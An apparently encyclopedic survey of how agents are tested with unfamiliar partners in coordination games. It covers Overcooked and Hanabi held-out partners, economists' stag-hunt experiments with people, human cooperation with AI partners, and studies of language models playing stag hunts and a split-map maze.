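Held-out partners can still closely resemble the partners an agent trained with. Strouse and colleagues' held-out self-play agents came from the same procedure as the training pool, with new seeds and, in some cases, different networks. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tested agents with partners produced by a different procedure, in a game where neither player can succeed alone. Fictitious Co-Play's scores fell, while the scores of agents trained with partners that had human-like limits on perception and movement did not. The paper's planned trial with people has not yet taken place.

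*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a set of tools for making test partners more varied. The tools train each candidate partner on the game's normal score plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, such as picking up a dish. They then train a best response to each candidate and choose a group of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.

The last step avoids counting the same test twice. A cook who fetches onions quickly and one who fetches them slowly behave differently, but both may need a partner who serves the soup. Wang and colleagues measure the variety of a group by the determinant of a table of similarities between best responses. For two partners, if each response's similarity to itself is 1, this equals

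1 − *c*²,

where *c* is the similarity between the two best responses. It is 0.19 if *c* is 0.9 and 0.96 if *c* is 0.2, so the second pair makes a much better test. An agent's score with each partner is then compared with the score of that partner's best response, as *JaxAHT* also recommends.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selects partners in a similar way. It picks 12 held-out partners from 60 candidates for each Overcooked kitchen and runs ten games with each, half of them with the roles reversed. All the candidates that Wang and colleagues generate have the normal score as part of their goal, which stops them from sabotaging the game. This is sensible for a cooking game, but even a deliberately varied set then contains no partner that would rather take a smaller reward it can get alone, like the hare in the stag hunt.

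In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi test partners on a large collection of human games. They released 3,079 of the games, from which teams can learn how people play. But they kept the partners on their own server so that nobody could train with them, a precaution that the Malmo contest lacked.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with these partners and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions experienced players agree on before a game. The first three rows show reinforcement learning agents that were not given such conventions. Off-belief learning, in the third row, limits what an agent can infer from its partner's past moves.

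| Agent | Cross-play within its method | With partners trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

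Extra randomness raised cross-play from 15.63 to 24.43 but didn't help with the partners trained on human games. Agents from one method can agree almost perfectly on a way of playing that outsiders don't share. High cross-play within a method may be necessary for working with strangers, as Chirra and colleagues say, but by itself it is weak evidence that an agent can work with them.

### Policies written as programs

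The last three rows of the table come from a new approach in which a language model reads a description of the game, writes a policy as an ordinary program, tests it by having it play with copies of itself, and revises it for up to two hours. The language model takes no part in the games that follow. Each run starts afresh from a differently worded request, without access to the programs from other runs. In the last row, the researchers used such a program to steer the training of a neural network, combining the program's conventions with the skill gained from long practice.

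Chirra and colleagues also tried the approach on the harder kitchens designed by Gessler and colleagues, where each cook sees only nearby squares and only one can see which recipe to make. In the "grounded" kitchen, that cook can give up points to reveal the recipe to the other, much like turning the card face up. In the "test-time" kitchen, the cooks have to establish a code during the game by seeing which deliveries succeed. In the "demonstration" kitchen, one cook shows the recipe by starting to make it. The table gives cross-play scores in the simpler version of each kitchen, where wrong deliveries can make a score negative.

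| Training method | Grounded | Test-time | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 | −81 | 36 |
| Self-play with added starts | −17 | −55 | 112 |
| Other-Play | 4 | −3 | 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 46 | 6 | 1 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 172 | 196 |

Adding starting states to training was not enough here, which supports Gessler and colleagues' view that the new kitchens require real coordination. Fictitious Co-Play also did poorly, though Gessler and colleagues had used a small pool of training partners and thought a larger one might help. The programs scored far higher without such a pool. Claude Fable 5.1 did sometimes write alternative partners to test its program against, which may have provided some of the same variety.

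Two programs by the same language model are arguably not strangers, because the model brings the same background knowledge to both. Chirra and colleagues respond that programs by different companies' models also worked well together, scoring above the best earlier cross-play results in every kitchen tested. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's six kitchens, and the approach also succeeded in two newly designed ones, so the models were probably not reciting known solutions. The models still learned from much of the same human writing, which may help their programs cooperate with people, who share some of that background. The experiments did not include human players. The models also wrote new programs for each kitchen, so the results don't show that a program written for one kitchen would work in another.

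### What trials with people add

Unlike test programs, people form opinions about their partner and adjust to it. They may also value things the score leaves out. In Jha and colleagues' trial, the agent with the highest score was not the one people liked best. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore counts collisions per delivery and asks people how smoothly the work went. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used Hanabi to develop questionnaires for this purpose. Each of its 94 players played two games with another person, two with a hand-written agent and two with a learned one.

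The choice of human partners matters as much as the choice of programs. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents and a group of human experts with over 500 hours of play teamed up with a range of strangers, who did not know which partners were artificial. Both agents scored higher than the experts overall, but the experts did clearly better than the agents when paired with other experts, although each group played few games. The agents had an advantage with less experienced players, whose habits the experts may have found harder to predict.

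Trials in Overcooked cover a narrower range of situations than one might expect from the number of participants. The CoMeDi trial used the Coordination Ring kitchen, and the trials by Jha's and Zhang's groups used Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each trial had new people, but the two small kitchens limited how they could surprise an agent. Games in Jha's and Zhang's trials also lasted only 200 steps, which left little time for a person and an agent to get used to each other.

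## Experiments with people in stag hunts

The Malmo contest's organizers promised human partners but used none in the evaluation. Economists have run stag hunts with people for more than thirty years, at first with people playing each other and later with people playing programs. These experiments give some idea of how human partners would have played with the contest's agents.

### How often people hunt

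*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data on 970 people from eight experiments. In each experiment, people played in pairs, chose at the same time without talking, and changed partners between rounds. By the eighth round, the share hunting the stag ranged from 0% in some games to 100% in another.

To study these differences, Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own experiment, with 70 people in its main version. Each person played 16 stag hunts side by side on one screen for 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Partners earned 90 points each if both hunted stag and 60 each if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, their payoffs varied from game to game.

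The hare's value in these games depends on the partner's choice, so the belief threshold is no longer *h* / *s*. It is

loss from hunting alone / (loss from hunting alone + loss from taking a hare while the partner hunts).

Each loss is the payoff from matching the partner minus the payoff from not matching. If a lone stag hunter gets 20 instead of 60, and a hare hunter gets 45 instead of 90, the losses are 40 and 45, and the threshold is 40/85, or 47%. The table shows seven of the 16 games.

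| Belief threshold | Lone stag hunter gets | Hare hunter gets if the partner hunts stag | Hunted stag in round 1 | Hunted stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40 | 25 | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 30 | 45 | 74% | 80% |
| 47% | 20 | 45 | 59% | 40% |
| 55% | 30 | 65 | 56% | 36% |
| 67% | 10 | 65 | 44% | 10% |
| 80% | 40 | 85 | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | 10 | 85 | 40% | 9% |

People generally hunted more when the threshold was lower, and the differences grew with repetition. But in the last round, people hunted more often at a threshold of 80% than at 47%, even though the joint hunt was risk-dominant at 47% and not at 80%.

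Separate groups playing the same game could also end up hunting stag at very different rates. At a threshold of 43%, more than 90% of members hunted stag in one session, while the share fell below 20% in another.

Dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain why people took hares. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 people in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method meant to remove the effect of attitudes to risk. These people made much the same choices as the other participants.

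Playing many games at once did affect how often people hunted stag. At a threshold of 62%, the share hunting stag fell from 47% to 20% when the game was one of 16 on the screen. When people played only that game, the share rose to a high level, even though hunting hare was still risk-dominant. A human partner can therefore play the same game differently depending on what else they are doing.

### The cost of a wrong choice

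Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) kept the threshold at 80% in three games but varied how much players lost by choosing wrongly. They recruited eight groups of eight people for each game, and each group played 75 rounds. The next table gives early results from Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data. Losses are shown as multiples of what a player gains when both hunt stag instead of hares. The figures for the first game include people from a later experiment with the same payoffs.

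| Loss from taking a hare while the partner hunts | Loss from hunting alone | Hunted stag in round 1 | Hunted stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

All three populations started below the threshold, so the theory of large populations predicts a drift towards hunting hares. The drift was slow when mistakes reduced payoffs only slightly, because people had little reason to change.

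Another explanation is that the hare became relatively safer from one game to the next. The gap between its best and worst payoffs was two thirds as large as the stag's in the first game, but only a ninth as large in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes a follow-up that separated the two explanations. Increasing the payoff people lost by choosing wrongly had no effect when this ratio stayed constant, while lowering the ratio made people take hares much more often.

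### Larger groups and talk before play

In one many-player version of the stag hunt, each player chooses an effort level and earns

*a* × lowest effort in the group − *b* × own effort,

where *a* is larger than *b*. Everyone does best if all choose the highest effort, but one lazy member wastes everyone else's. If *a* is twice *b*, an extra unit of effort pays only if the chance that everybody else makes it is above one half. Suppose each of the others will do so with a probability of 90%. With one partner, the extra effort is worthwhile. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others make it is only 23%.

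In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people tried this, and effort quickly collapsed to the lowest level. Pairs who kept the same partner usually reached the highest level. This fits Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what the others will do, and finds that the traditional refinements of equilibrium theory don't explain it.

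Communicating beforehand can help players cooperate. In 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues ran an experiment with a threshold of 80%. Nearly everyone took hares when they couldn't communicate, but most hunted the stag when both players could first announce a choice, even though the announcements were not binding.

The economist Robert Aumann doubted that players should put much trust in such promises. If a hare is worth more when the partner hunts stag, a player who plans to hunt hare still wants her partner to hunt stag, so she has a reason to promise that she will hunt stag too. In Cooper's game a hare was worth the same whatever the partner did, which removed this reason to lie. A later experiment that tested Aumann's argument was inconclusive. Players in Pig Chase couldn't send messages, so they could show their intentions only by moving.

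### When the partner is a program

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had 205 people play one round of a stag hunt with a threshold of 50%. Some played with another person, and others with an AI agent that imitated human choices. Of those playing with a person, 86% cooperated, compared with 80% of those playing with the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similar shares expected their partner to cooperate, 78% with a person and 79% with the AI.

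In other games, people cooperated less with the AI than with other people. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with the AI. In a trust game, 75% returned a person's cooperation but only 34% returned the AI's, although they knew that it had already cooperated. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people expect AI to be cooperative and are more willing to exploit it. Players can't gain by exploiting a partner in a stag hunt, because a player who expects her partner to hunt stag earns most by hunting stag too.

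A much larger trial did find a drop in cooperation in the stag hunt. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, asked 1,936 people what they would do if their partner chose for themselves and what they would do if ChatGPT chose on the partner's behalf. In the first case 76% cooperated, and in the second 70% did. The threshold was again 50%, and the gap was about the same size as in Karpus and colleagues' experiment, which was too small to detect it reliably. Together, the two results therefore fit a modest drop in cooperation with artificial partners better than no drop.

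The penalty seems to come from knowing that the partner is an AI. People who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was choosing behaved much as they did with a person, although they expected others to delegate the choice to ChatGPT. Afterwards, participants rated AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, giving AI 2.08 and humans 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4.

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that the drop in cooperation would lower stag-hunt payoffs by 7.4% if both players thought they were facing an AI. The study used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, and people's opinions of such systems may have changed since then.

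The penalty also isn't universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) found that people in Japan cooperated with AI as much as with humans in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, while Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans. Other details of a game can matter more than the partner's label. In one-shot stag hunts described in *Loss avoidance during social interactions* (2025), cooperation ranged from 77% to 99% depending on how the payoffs involved losses.

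### What people learn from a partner's behaviour

Over several rounds, people also respond to what their partner does. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a program played ten rounds of a shared-fund game as a group. The researchers labelled the program as either a human or an AI, and gave it a generous, reciprocating or selfish strategy. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not.

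Always cooperating isn't necessarily the best way to get people to cooperate. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with partners before each of ten rounds and knew whether each partner was a machine. They cooperated with fair language-model agents about as much as with people, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperated. Neither of these experiments used a stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a generous partner, so the finding about agents that always cooperated may not carry over.

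Some direct evidence comes from a grid game close to Pig Chase. *Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents* describes its five-by-five board, with a hare at each side and a stag that both players must stand next to in order to catch it. According to *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making*, people took longer over their moves with a partner that learned than with four partners that followed fixed strategies. They also took longer routes in games they lost, and may have been trying to guide the learning partner towards the stag, which a scripted partner never does for an agent.

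### Pig Chase with human players

For *Examining the Effects of Race on Human-AI Cooperation*, Atkins, Brown and Dancy (2021) built a simplified Pig Chase for web browsers and recruited 186 Americans, about half of them Black and half White. They told a third of the participants that their AI partner had trained on a predominantly Black population, told another third that it had trained on a predominantly White one, and told the rest nothing about race. In fact, every participant had the same partner, a program that took the shortest path to the pig, like Microsoft's Focused script.

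Participants played 15 rounds, the first three for practice. In the eighth, the instructions told them to leave by the right-hand exit, as a check that they were paying attention. The table gives the average final scores.

| Participants | AI described as trained on Black people | AI described as trained on White people | Race not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 22.6 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| White | 24.1 | 39.1 | 62.6 |

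The differences look large, but each average comes from only about 31 people. White participants scored significantly higher overall. Neither the description of the AI (*p* = 0.64) nor its combination with the participant's race (*p* = 0.17) had a significant effect. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* cites this trial as showing that the combination affected performance, but the original analysis doesn't establish that.

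That 2025 paper reports a larger trial of its own, with 935 people in the analysis. The trial added participants of other races and showed some people a photograph along with the description. This time the combination had a significant effect (*p* < 0.01). Judging by the reported statistics, it accounts for a little under 3% of the variation in scores.

A score is also an indirect measure of willingness to cooperate. In every condition, people caught the pig in 60 to 70% of rounds and left in 9 to 12%, so much of the difference in scores probably comes from how many steps people used. People may waste steps because they distrust their partner or because they play clumsily.

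Even the exits are hard to interpret. The paper treats them as selfish or uncooperative choices, but its analysis excluded only the three practice rounds. If the analysis included the eighth round, when the instructions told everyone to leave, following that instruction would alone produce an exit rate of about 8%. Voluntary exits would then have been rare, as one would expect with a partner that always goes after the pig.

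Participants described the AI partner differently even though its program was the same. Atkins and colleagues told some of them that the AI's training population was Black. In that group, 15 Black participants but only 4 White participants wrote that the AI was cooperating. These answers measure what participants believed, or were willing to report, about the same behaviour.

### The cognitive model

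The 2025 paper also tries to explain how participants made their decisions, using a simulated player in ACT-R, the model of human thinking that Brill and Dancy had used. The simulated player repeatedly checks whether its partner is getting closer to the pig. If the partner moves away on two checks in a row, the player leaves. If the player reaches the pig first, it turns on the spot until the partner arrives, losing a point with each turn. It learns which rules to use as HogRider learned its Q-values, by moving each rule's value part of the way towards the reward that followed.

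The researchers ran the model more than 150 times and compared its running score with people's. The fit (*R*²) was 0.96 for participants who were neither Black nor White when the description mentioned race, between 0.84 and 0.93 for White participants, and below 0.5 for Black participants.

These figures are weak evidence about strategy. A running total can rise at a similar rate for different reasons, so a close match doesn't show that people followed the model's rules. Only 79 of the 935 participants turned on the spot as the model does, yet the researchers adjusted this habit in the model to improve the fit. They also used one baseline model for all conditions, so it can't explain why a description of the AI would change anyone's play. A better test would predict each person's next move, including when they leave.

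### Designing a test with human partners

The contest's payoffs would have made it hard to see whether people trusted an agent, because a person might doubt the agent and still find the pig worth chasing. Before step costs, chasing the pig earns more points on average than leaving if the partner is more than 20% likely to cooperate. In Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, nearly everyone was hunting by the last round when this threshold was 24%. If the exit were worth 15 points instead of 5, the threshold would be 60%, and an agent that looked unreliable would lose more of its partners.

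Organisers would also have to describe every agent in the same way, since the description alone can shift cooperation by several percentage points. To measure this effect, they could describe the same agent in different ways, as Atkins and colleagues did.

Small trials can miss effects of this size. An experimenter would need about 850 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 76% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Karpus and colleagues had about 100 in each group, and HogRider's comparison with people used ten students. If participants play with each other as well as with the agent, the experimenter also needs many separate sessions, because people in the same session can influence each other's choice of stag or hare.

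In most of the large trials, people made a single choice, so there were no moves to observe. The Pig Chase trials recorded moves but used only one kind of partner. A more informative trial would record each move as people played several rounds with different agents. Researchers could also ask players before each round whether they expect the agent to help, as Karpus and colleagues did in their one-shot game. If a player then walks to the exit, the answer would help researchers tell whether the player distrusted the agent or was impatient with a slow hunt.

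## Language models as partners

Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs that played the games. A language model can also play a game itself. The experimenter describes the situation in a text prompt, the model replies with a move, and the experimenter describes the result in the next prompt.

A language model has usually had no training in the particular game, so it has no training partners in the ordinary sense, and experimenters can't be sure which partners count as held out. Its training text probably included discussions of the stag hunt, though, including the standard analysis. It can also exchange messages with its partner, which Pig Chase players could not do. Companies replace their models often, so each result below applies only to the models named.

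### Standing in for people in a grid stag hunt

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tested whether language models could replace human players when researchers train other agents. Their game has two hunters, a stag and two hares on a five-by-five grid. The prompt offered 5 points for catching the stag with the other player and 1 point for a hare. If a lone stag hunter gets nothing, the belief threshold is 20%, as in the Malmo contest, so the joint hunt is easy to justify. (The paper's payoff matrix instead gives the lone stag hunter 1 point and the other player's hare nothing. This is probably a transposition, since it would leave a player no reason to prefer the hare.)

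The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all from 2024. For each of 15 grids, the model received four distances, from each player to the stag and to the nearest hare, and answered "stag" or "hare". Justus and Baber compared the answers with earlier choices by two expert judges and by 30 people who knew little game theory. The table shows how often each agreed with the experts. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

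| | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | about 0 |
| People | 53% | 0.07 |
| Always answering "hare" | 55% | 0 |

The two larger models chose much as the experts did, which makes them poor substitutes for the people they were meant to replace, who barely agreed with the experts. Each percentage comes from 150 comparisons over only 15 grids, so it is less precise than if it came from 150 independent decisions.

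Justus and Baber then added a line such as "You are risk averse" to the prompt. This shifted both larger models towards hunting hares, and the opposite instruction shifted them towards hunting the stag. A researcher could use these instructions to create varied practice partners, but would still need to know how common each kind of person is.

In the last experiment, the models chose each step on the grid, and so did ten people. The second hunter followed a script. Justus and Baber describe the models' paths as similar to people's, but they support this with drawings of a few games and don't measure the similarity. Since the script never responded to the other hunter, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can get a hesitant partner to cooperate.

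### Two halves of a map

A stag hunt with one-word answers does not use a language model's ability to talk. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that depends on conversation. Two models must cross the same six-by-six maze. Each sees a text map with about half the squares hidden, but together the two maps show the whole maze. The models exchange messages freely for up to 50 turns, and a move counts only when both agree to it. The models succeed or fail together, so this is a common-payoff game.

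The score is

(*a* − *b*) / *a*,

where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. A pair that wanders away from the goal can score below zero.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 language models on mazes. Most scored above 0.5 when working alone with the whole map, and about half solved nearly every maze. About a third of the models did clearly worse when a single model received the map as two halves. Nearly all of them got worse again when each half went to a separate copy of the model. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies of it averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of games. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.99.

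The next table pairs different models. Each row lists first the model that scored higher with a copy of itself.

| Pair | First model with a copy | Second model with a copy | Together, first model starts | Together, second model starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
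| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A stronger partner usually helped the weaker model, and usually helped more if it spoke first. The opening messages may explain why. When o3 started, it shared its map, defined a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini started, it explained only what the symbols meant, and o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time. A pair can fail without an agreed coordinate system. Two copies of Grok 3 failed because one read (1,2) as row 1, column 2 and the other read it as column 1, row 2.

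Davidson and colleagues tested this explanation by having o3 write only the first message before a weaker model took over. That message raised the score substantially, although o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models helped less the longer they had already talked. This is better evidence than the transcripts alone, because the experimenters controlled which model wrote the first message.

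The gap between working alone and working together may be partly due to the test's design. A model working alone could review its whole route before submitting it, but a pair committed to each move as soon as both agreed. The prompt also included an instruction to hurry because the game was timed, which may have discouraged the models from exchanging full maps. Some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 explored the maze separately, which the grading program couldn't follow, so that model's score of 0.48 is probably too low.

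### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, asked entrants to design agents for unfamiliar partners, which neither of these studies did. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the contest as a successor to the Melting Pot contests, with conversation in place of movement on a grid.

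The contest had five kinds of social situation. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show discussed and then played short games, including stag hunts. A language model served as game master and determined what happened when a character tried to act.

Teams could practise on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the entries on 14 held-out scenarios with different places, times and numbers of players, and background characters the teams had not seen. As in Melting Pot, copies of the entry were a minority among strangers in some scenarios and the majority in others. Most strangers gave an entry some chance to cooperate, but the organisers included some who did not, to catch agents that cooperated with everyone. Finally, the best entries played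 each other, which was close to the test that the Malmo contest had lacked.

There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries clearly beat a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Entries did worst when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

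Several participants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out tests. This suggests the agents had become too specialised, but the held-out tests changed both the setting and the partners, so we can't tell which change lowered the scores. The average score is also hard to judge without knowing what a best response would have scored.

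Every entry had to run on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, and teams wrote only the code around it, such as memory and planning steps. This kept richer teams from buying an advantage. But the model sometimes produced nothing relevant to the game, and the result is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

### Stag hunts with newer models

Two research teams ran stag hunts on newer models in 2026. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, used DeepSeek V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. All players in a group ran on the same model. A successful stag hunter got 4 points, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and a hare was always worth 2. Honest groups earned close to the maximum of 4 points each.

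That result is weaker than it looks, because the fully honest groups were all pairs, and in some of their games one hunter was enough to catch the stag. The players also moved in turn and saw earlier players' choices, so the second player in an honest pair knew what the first had done and took no risk by joining the hunt.

In groups of five that needed three hunters, the experimenters secretly reversed some players' choices, so that a choice of stag was shown and scored as a hare. With one player reversed, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds. With four reversed, it succeeded in 12%, although at least three players had chosen the stag in 78% of rounds. Most of the failures therefore came from the reversal itself rather than from players losing confidence. The models did respond to what they saw, however. They were about 50 percentage points more likely to hunt the stag when all earlier reports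 were of stag than when none were.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) mixed models from different companies in groups of four. Each player sent one word to the others, and then all four chose stag or hare at the same time. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. A player who took a hare got 3, and anyone who hunted the stag while another player took a hare got nothing. A player should hunt the stag only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. If the others decide independently, each must be more than about 67% likely to hunt it.

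In groups of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, all the models hunted together in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a one-word message raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. These models could evidently use a signal to coordinate, even with a different model.

The models were less good at giving up on the stag. In another condition, one player always announced "stag" and then took a hare, so the others could never catch the stag. The others chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and still chose it 38% of the time in the fifth and last. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for good and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama kept hunting the stag and averaged 0.45. Taking a hare would have earned 3 points every round.

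El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types of behaviour, but GPT-4o's behaviour varied between groups. It permanently switched to hunting hares in all 27 trials in two sets of four-player groups, sometimes before anyone had deceived it. It did so in only 10 of 27 trials in groups of five and six, so a model's behaviour with one set of partners can be a poor guide to its behaviour with another.

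Ranking agents in a mixed team by how far they outscore their partners could favour those that contribute least. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports games in which groups of models contribute to a shared target. In a simulation that favoured whichever model earned more than the others in its group, Qwen3-235B did best because it contributed least. Groups then reached the target less often than when the researchers picked models at random.

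None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the models behind the programs that Chirra and colleagues tested. The results from Chirra and colleagues are the closest evidence on models that recent, but their games had no equivalent of the hare, the smaller reward a player can get without a partner.

### Does the model recall the game?

A model trained on text about the stag hunt could answer "stag" because textbooks call the joint hunt the better outcome. Justus and Baber named the game in their prompts. So did Liu and colleagues, who also told players to help the group reach the "best equilibrium". Llama 3.1 8B chose the stag almost nine times in ten in the grid experiment, even though the experts preferred the hare on slightly more than half the comparisons. It may have been repeating a familiar answer, or it may have been unable to use the distances.

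Other results are hard to explain by recall. Six of the seven models in Liu and colleagues' experiment generally hunted more often when the earlier reports made success more likely, which a memorised answer would not produce. The mazes in *The Collaboration Gap* were randomly generated, so their solutions could not have been in GPT-5's training data.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tried to prevent recall by replacing the names of the choices with neutral letters, such as J and F, but a model could still recognise a well-known game from its payoffs. The study covered 25 models and 38 games, and the models' coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85. These scores combine stag hunts with other games, including matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so they don't show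 how often any model hunted the stag.

A more direct test would separate the game's name from its payoffs. Experimenters could call a game a stag hunt but make the hare the better choice, then describe a real stag hunt as something else. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) offers suitable payoffs for the second case. Two agents choose between actions labelled "query" and "local". Both earn 0.55 if they query together and 0.35 if both stay local. An agent that queries alone loses 0.10, while its partner earns 0.50. Querying is the better choice only if the partner is more than 90% likely to query too, so a model that always aimed for the best joint outcome would do badly with most partners whose choices are uncertain.

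### How much depends on the wording

Some sensitivity to the prompt is reasonable, since a person told to avoid risk would also choose the hare more often. Such sensitivity is a problem for a test when a change that should barely matter alters the result, or when researchers change two things at once.

El Mir and colleagues' experiment with restricted messages is an example of the second. In some groups, players saw messages only from two neighbours, or only from one central player. The table shows how often all four players hunted the stag.

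| Who sees the messages | Players know the restriction | Players do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all of them | 70% | 100% |
| Each player sees two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Most see only the central player's | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that telling the models about the hidden messages destroyed cooperation, since losing the messages alone did little harm. But the prompts in the right-hand column also left out the number of players. A model that wasn't told there were four players may have acted as if it needed to convince only those whose messages it received. In the first row, where no messages were hidden, cooperation still rose from 70% to 100%, which suggests that the prompt itself mattered.

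To guard against smaller effects, Affonso randomized the letters and order of the options, so that a preference for one letter could not account for the averages. Affonso also planned to test other cover stories and instructions, but did not run those tests at scale. In the maze experiment, every pair received the same instructions, so wording can't explain why the same two models did better when one of them, rather than the other, spoke first. Wording could still explain part of the overall gap between working alone and working together.

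### Partners with similar training

Two copies of a model may cooperate well because they make the same assumptions, as agents from the same self-play run do. Models from the same company may also share some of these assumptions. The maze scores can help check this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same when paired with copies of themselves (0.36 and 0.39). The table shows the results when a larger model from each company started the conversation.

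| Model that starts | With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | With GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Each larger model did better with the smaller model from its own company. The differences are bigger than chance would usually produce, and the models' strength can't explain them, because the pattern reverses between the rows. Davidson and colleagues also found that the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models, after adjusting for the models' strength and family. But for two different models from the same company, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

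Shared training did not guarantee success. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini started. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move and never proposed the next one. A partner with different habits could break this loop. El Mir and colleagues' experiment with mixed groups also shows that models from several companies can agree on the stag.

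However, like the models that wrote programs for Hanabi, different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so they tend to have learned about the same games and interpret a one-word message such as "stag" in the same way. The overlap was greater in the Concordia contest, because the finalists all ran on one model. Affonso's results suggest that changing models within one company can matter as much as changing companies, so a team that tested its agent with one model would have to test it again with the next. In games where players could gain by defecting, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 nano 1.5%, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time and the later Gemini 3 Flash 57%.
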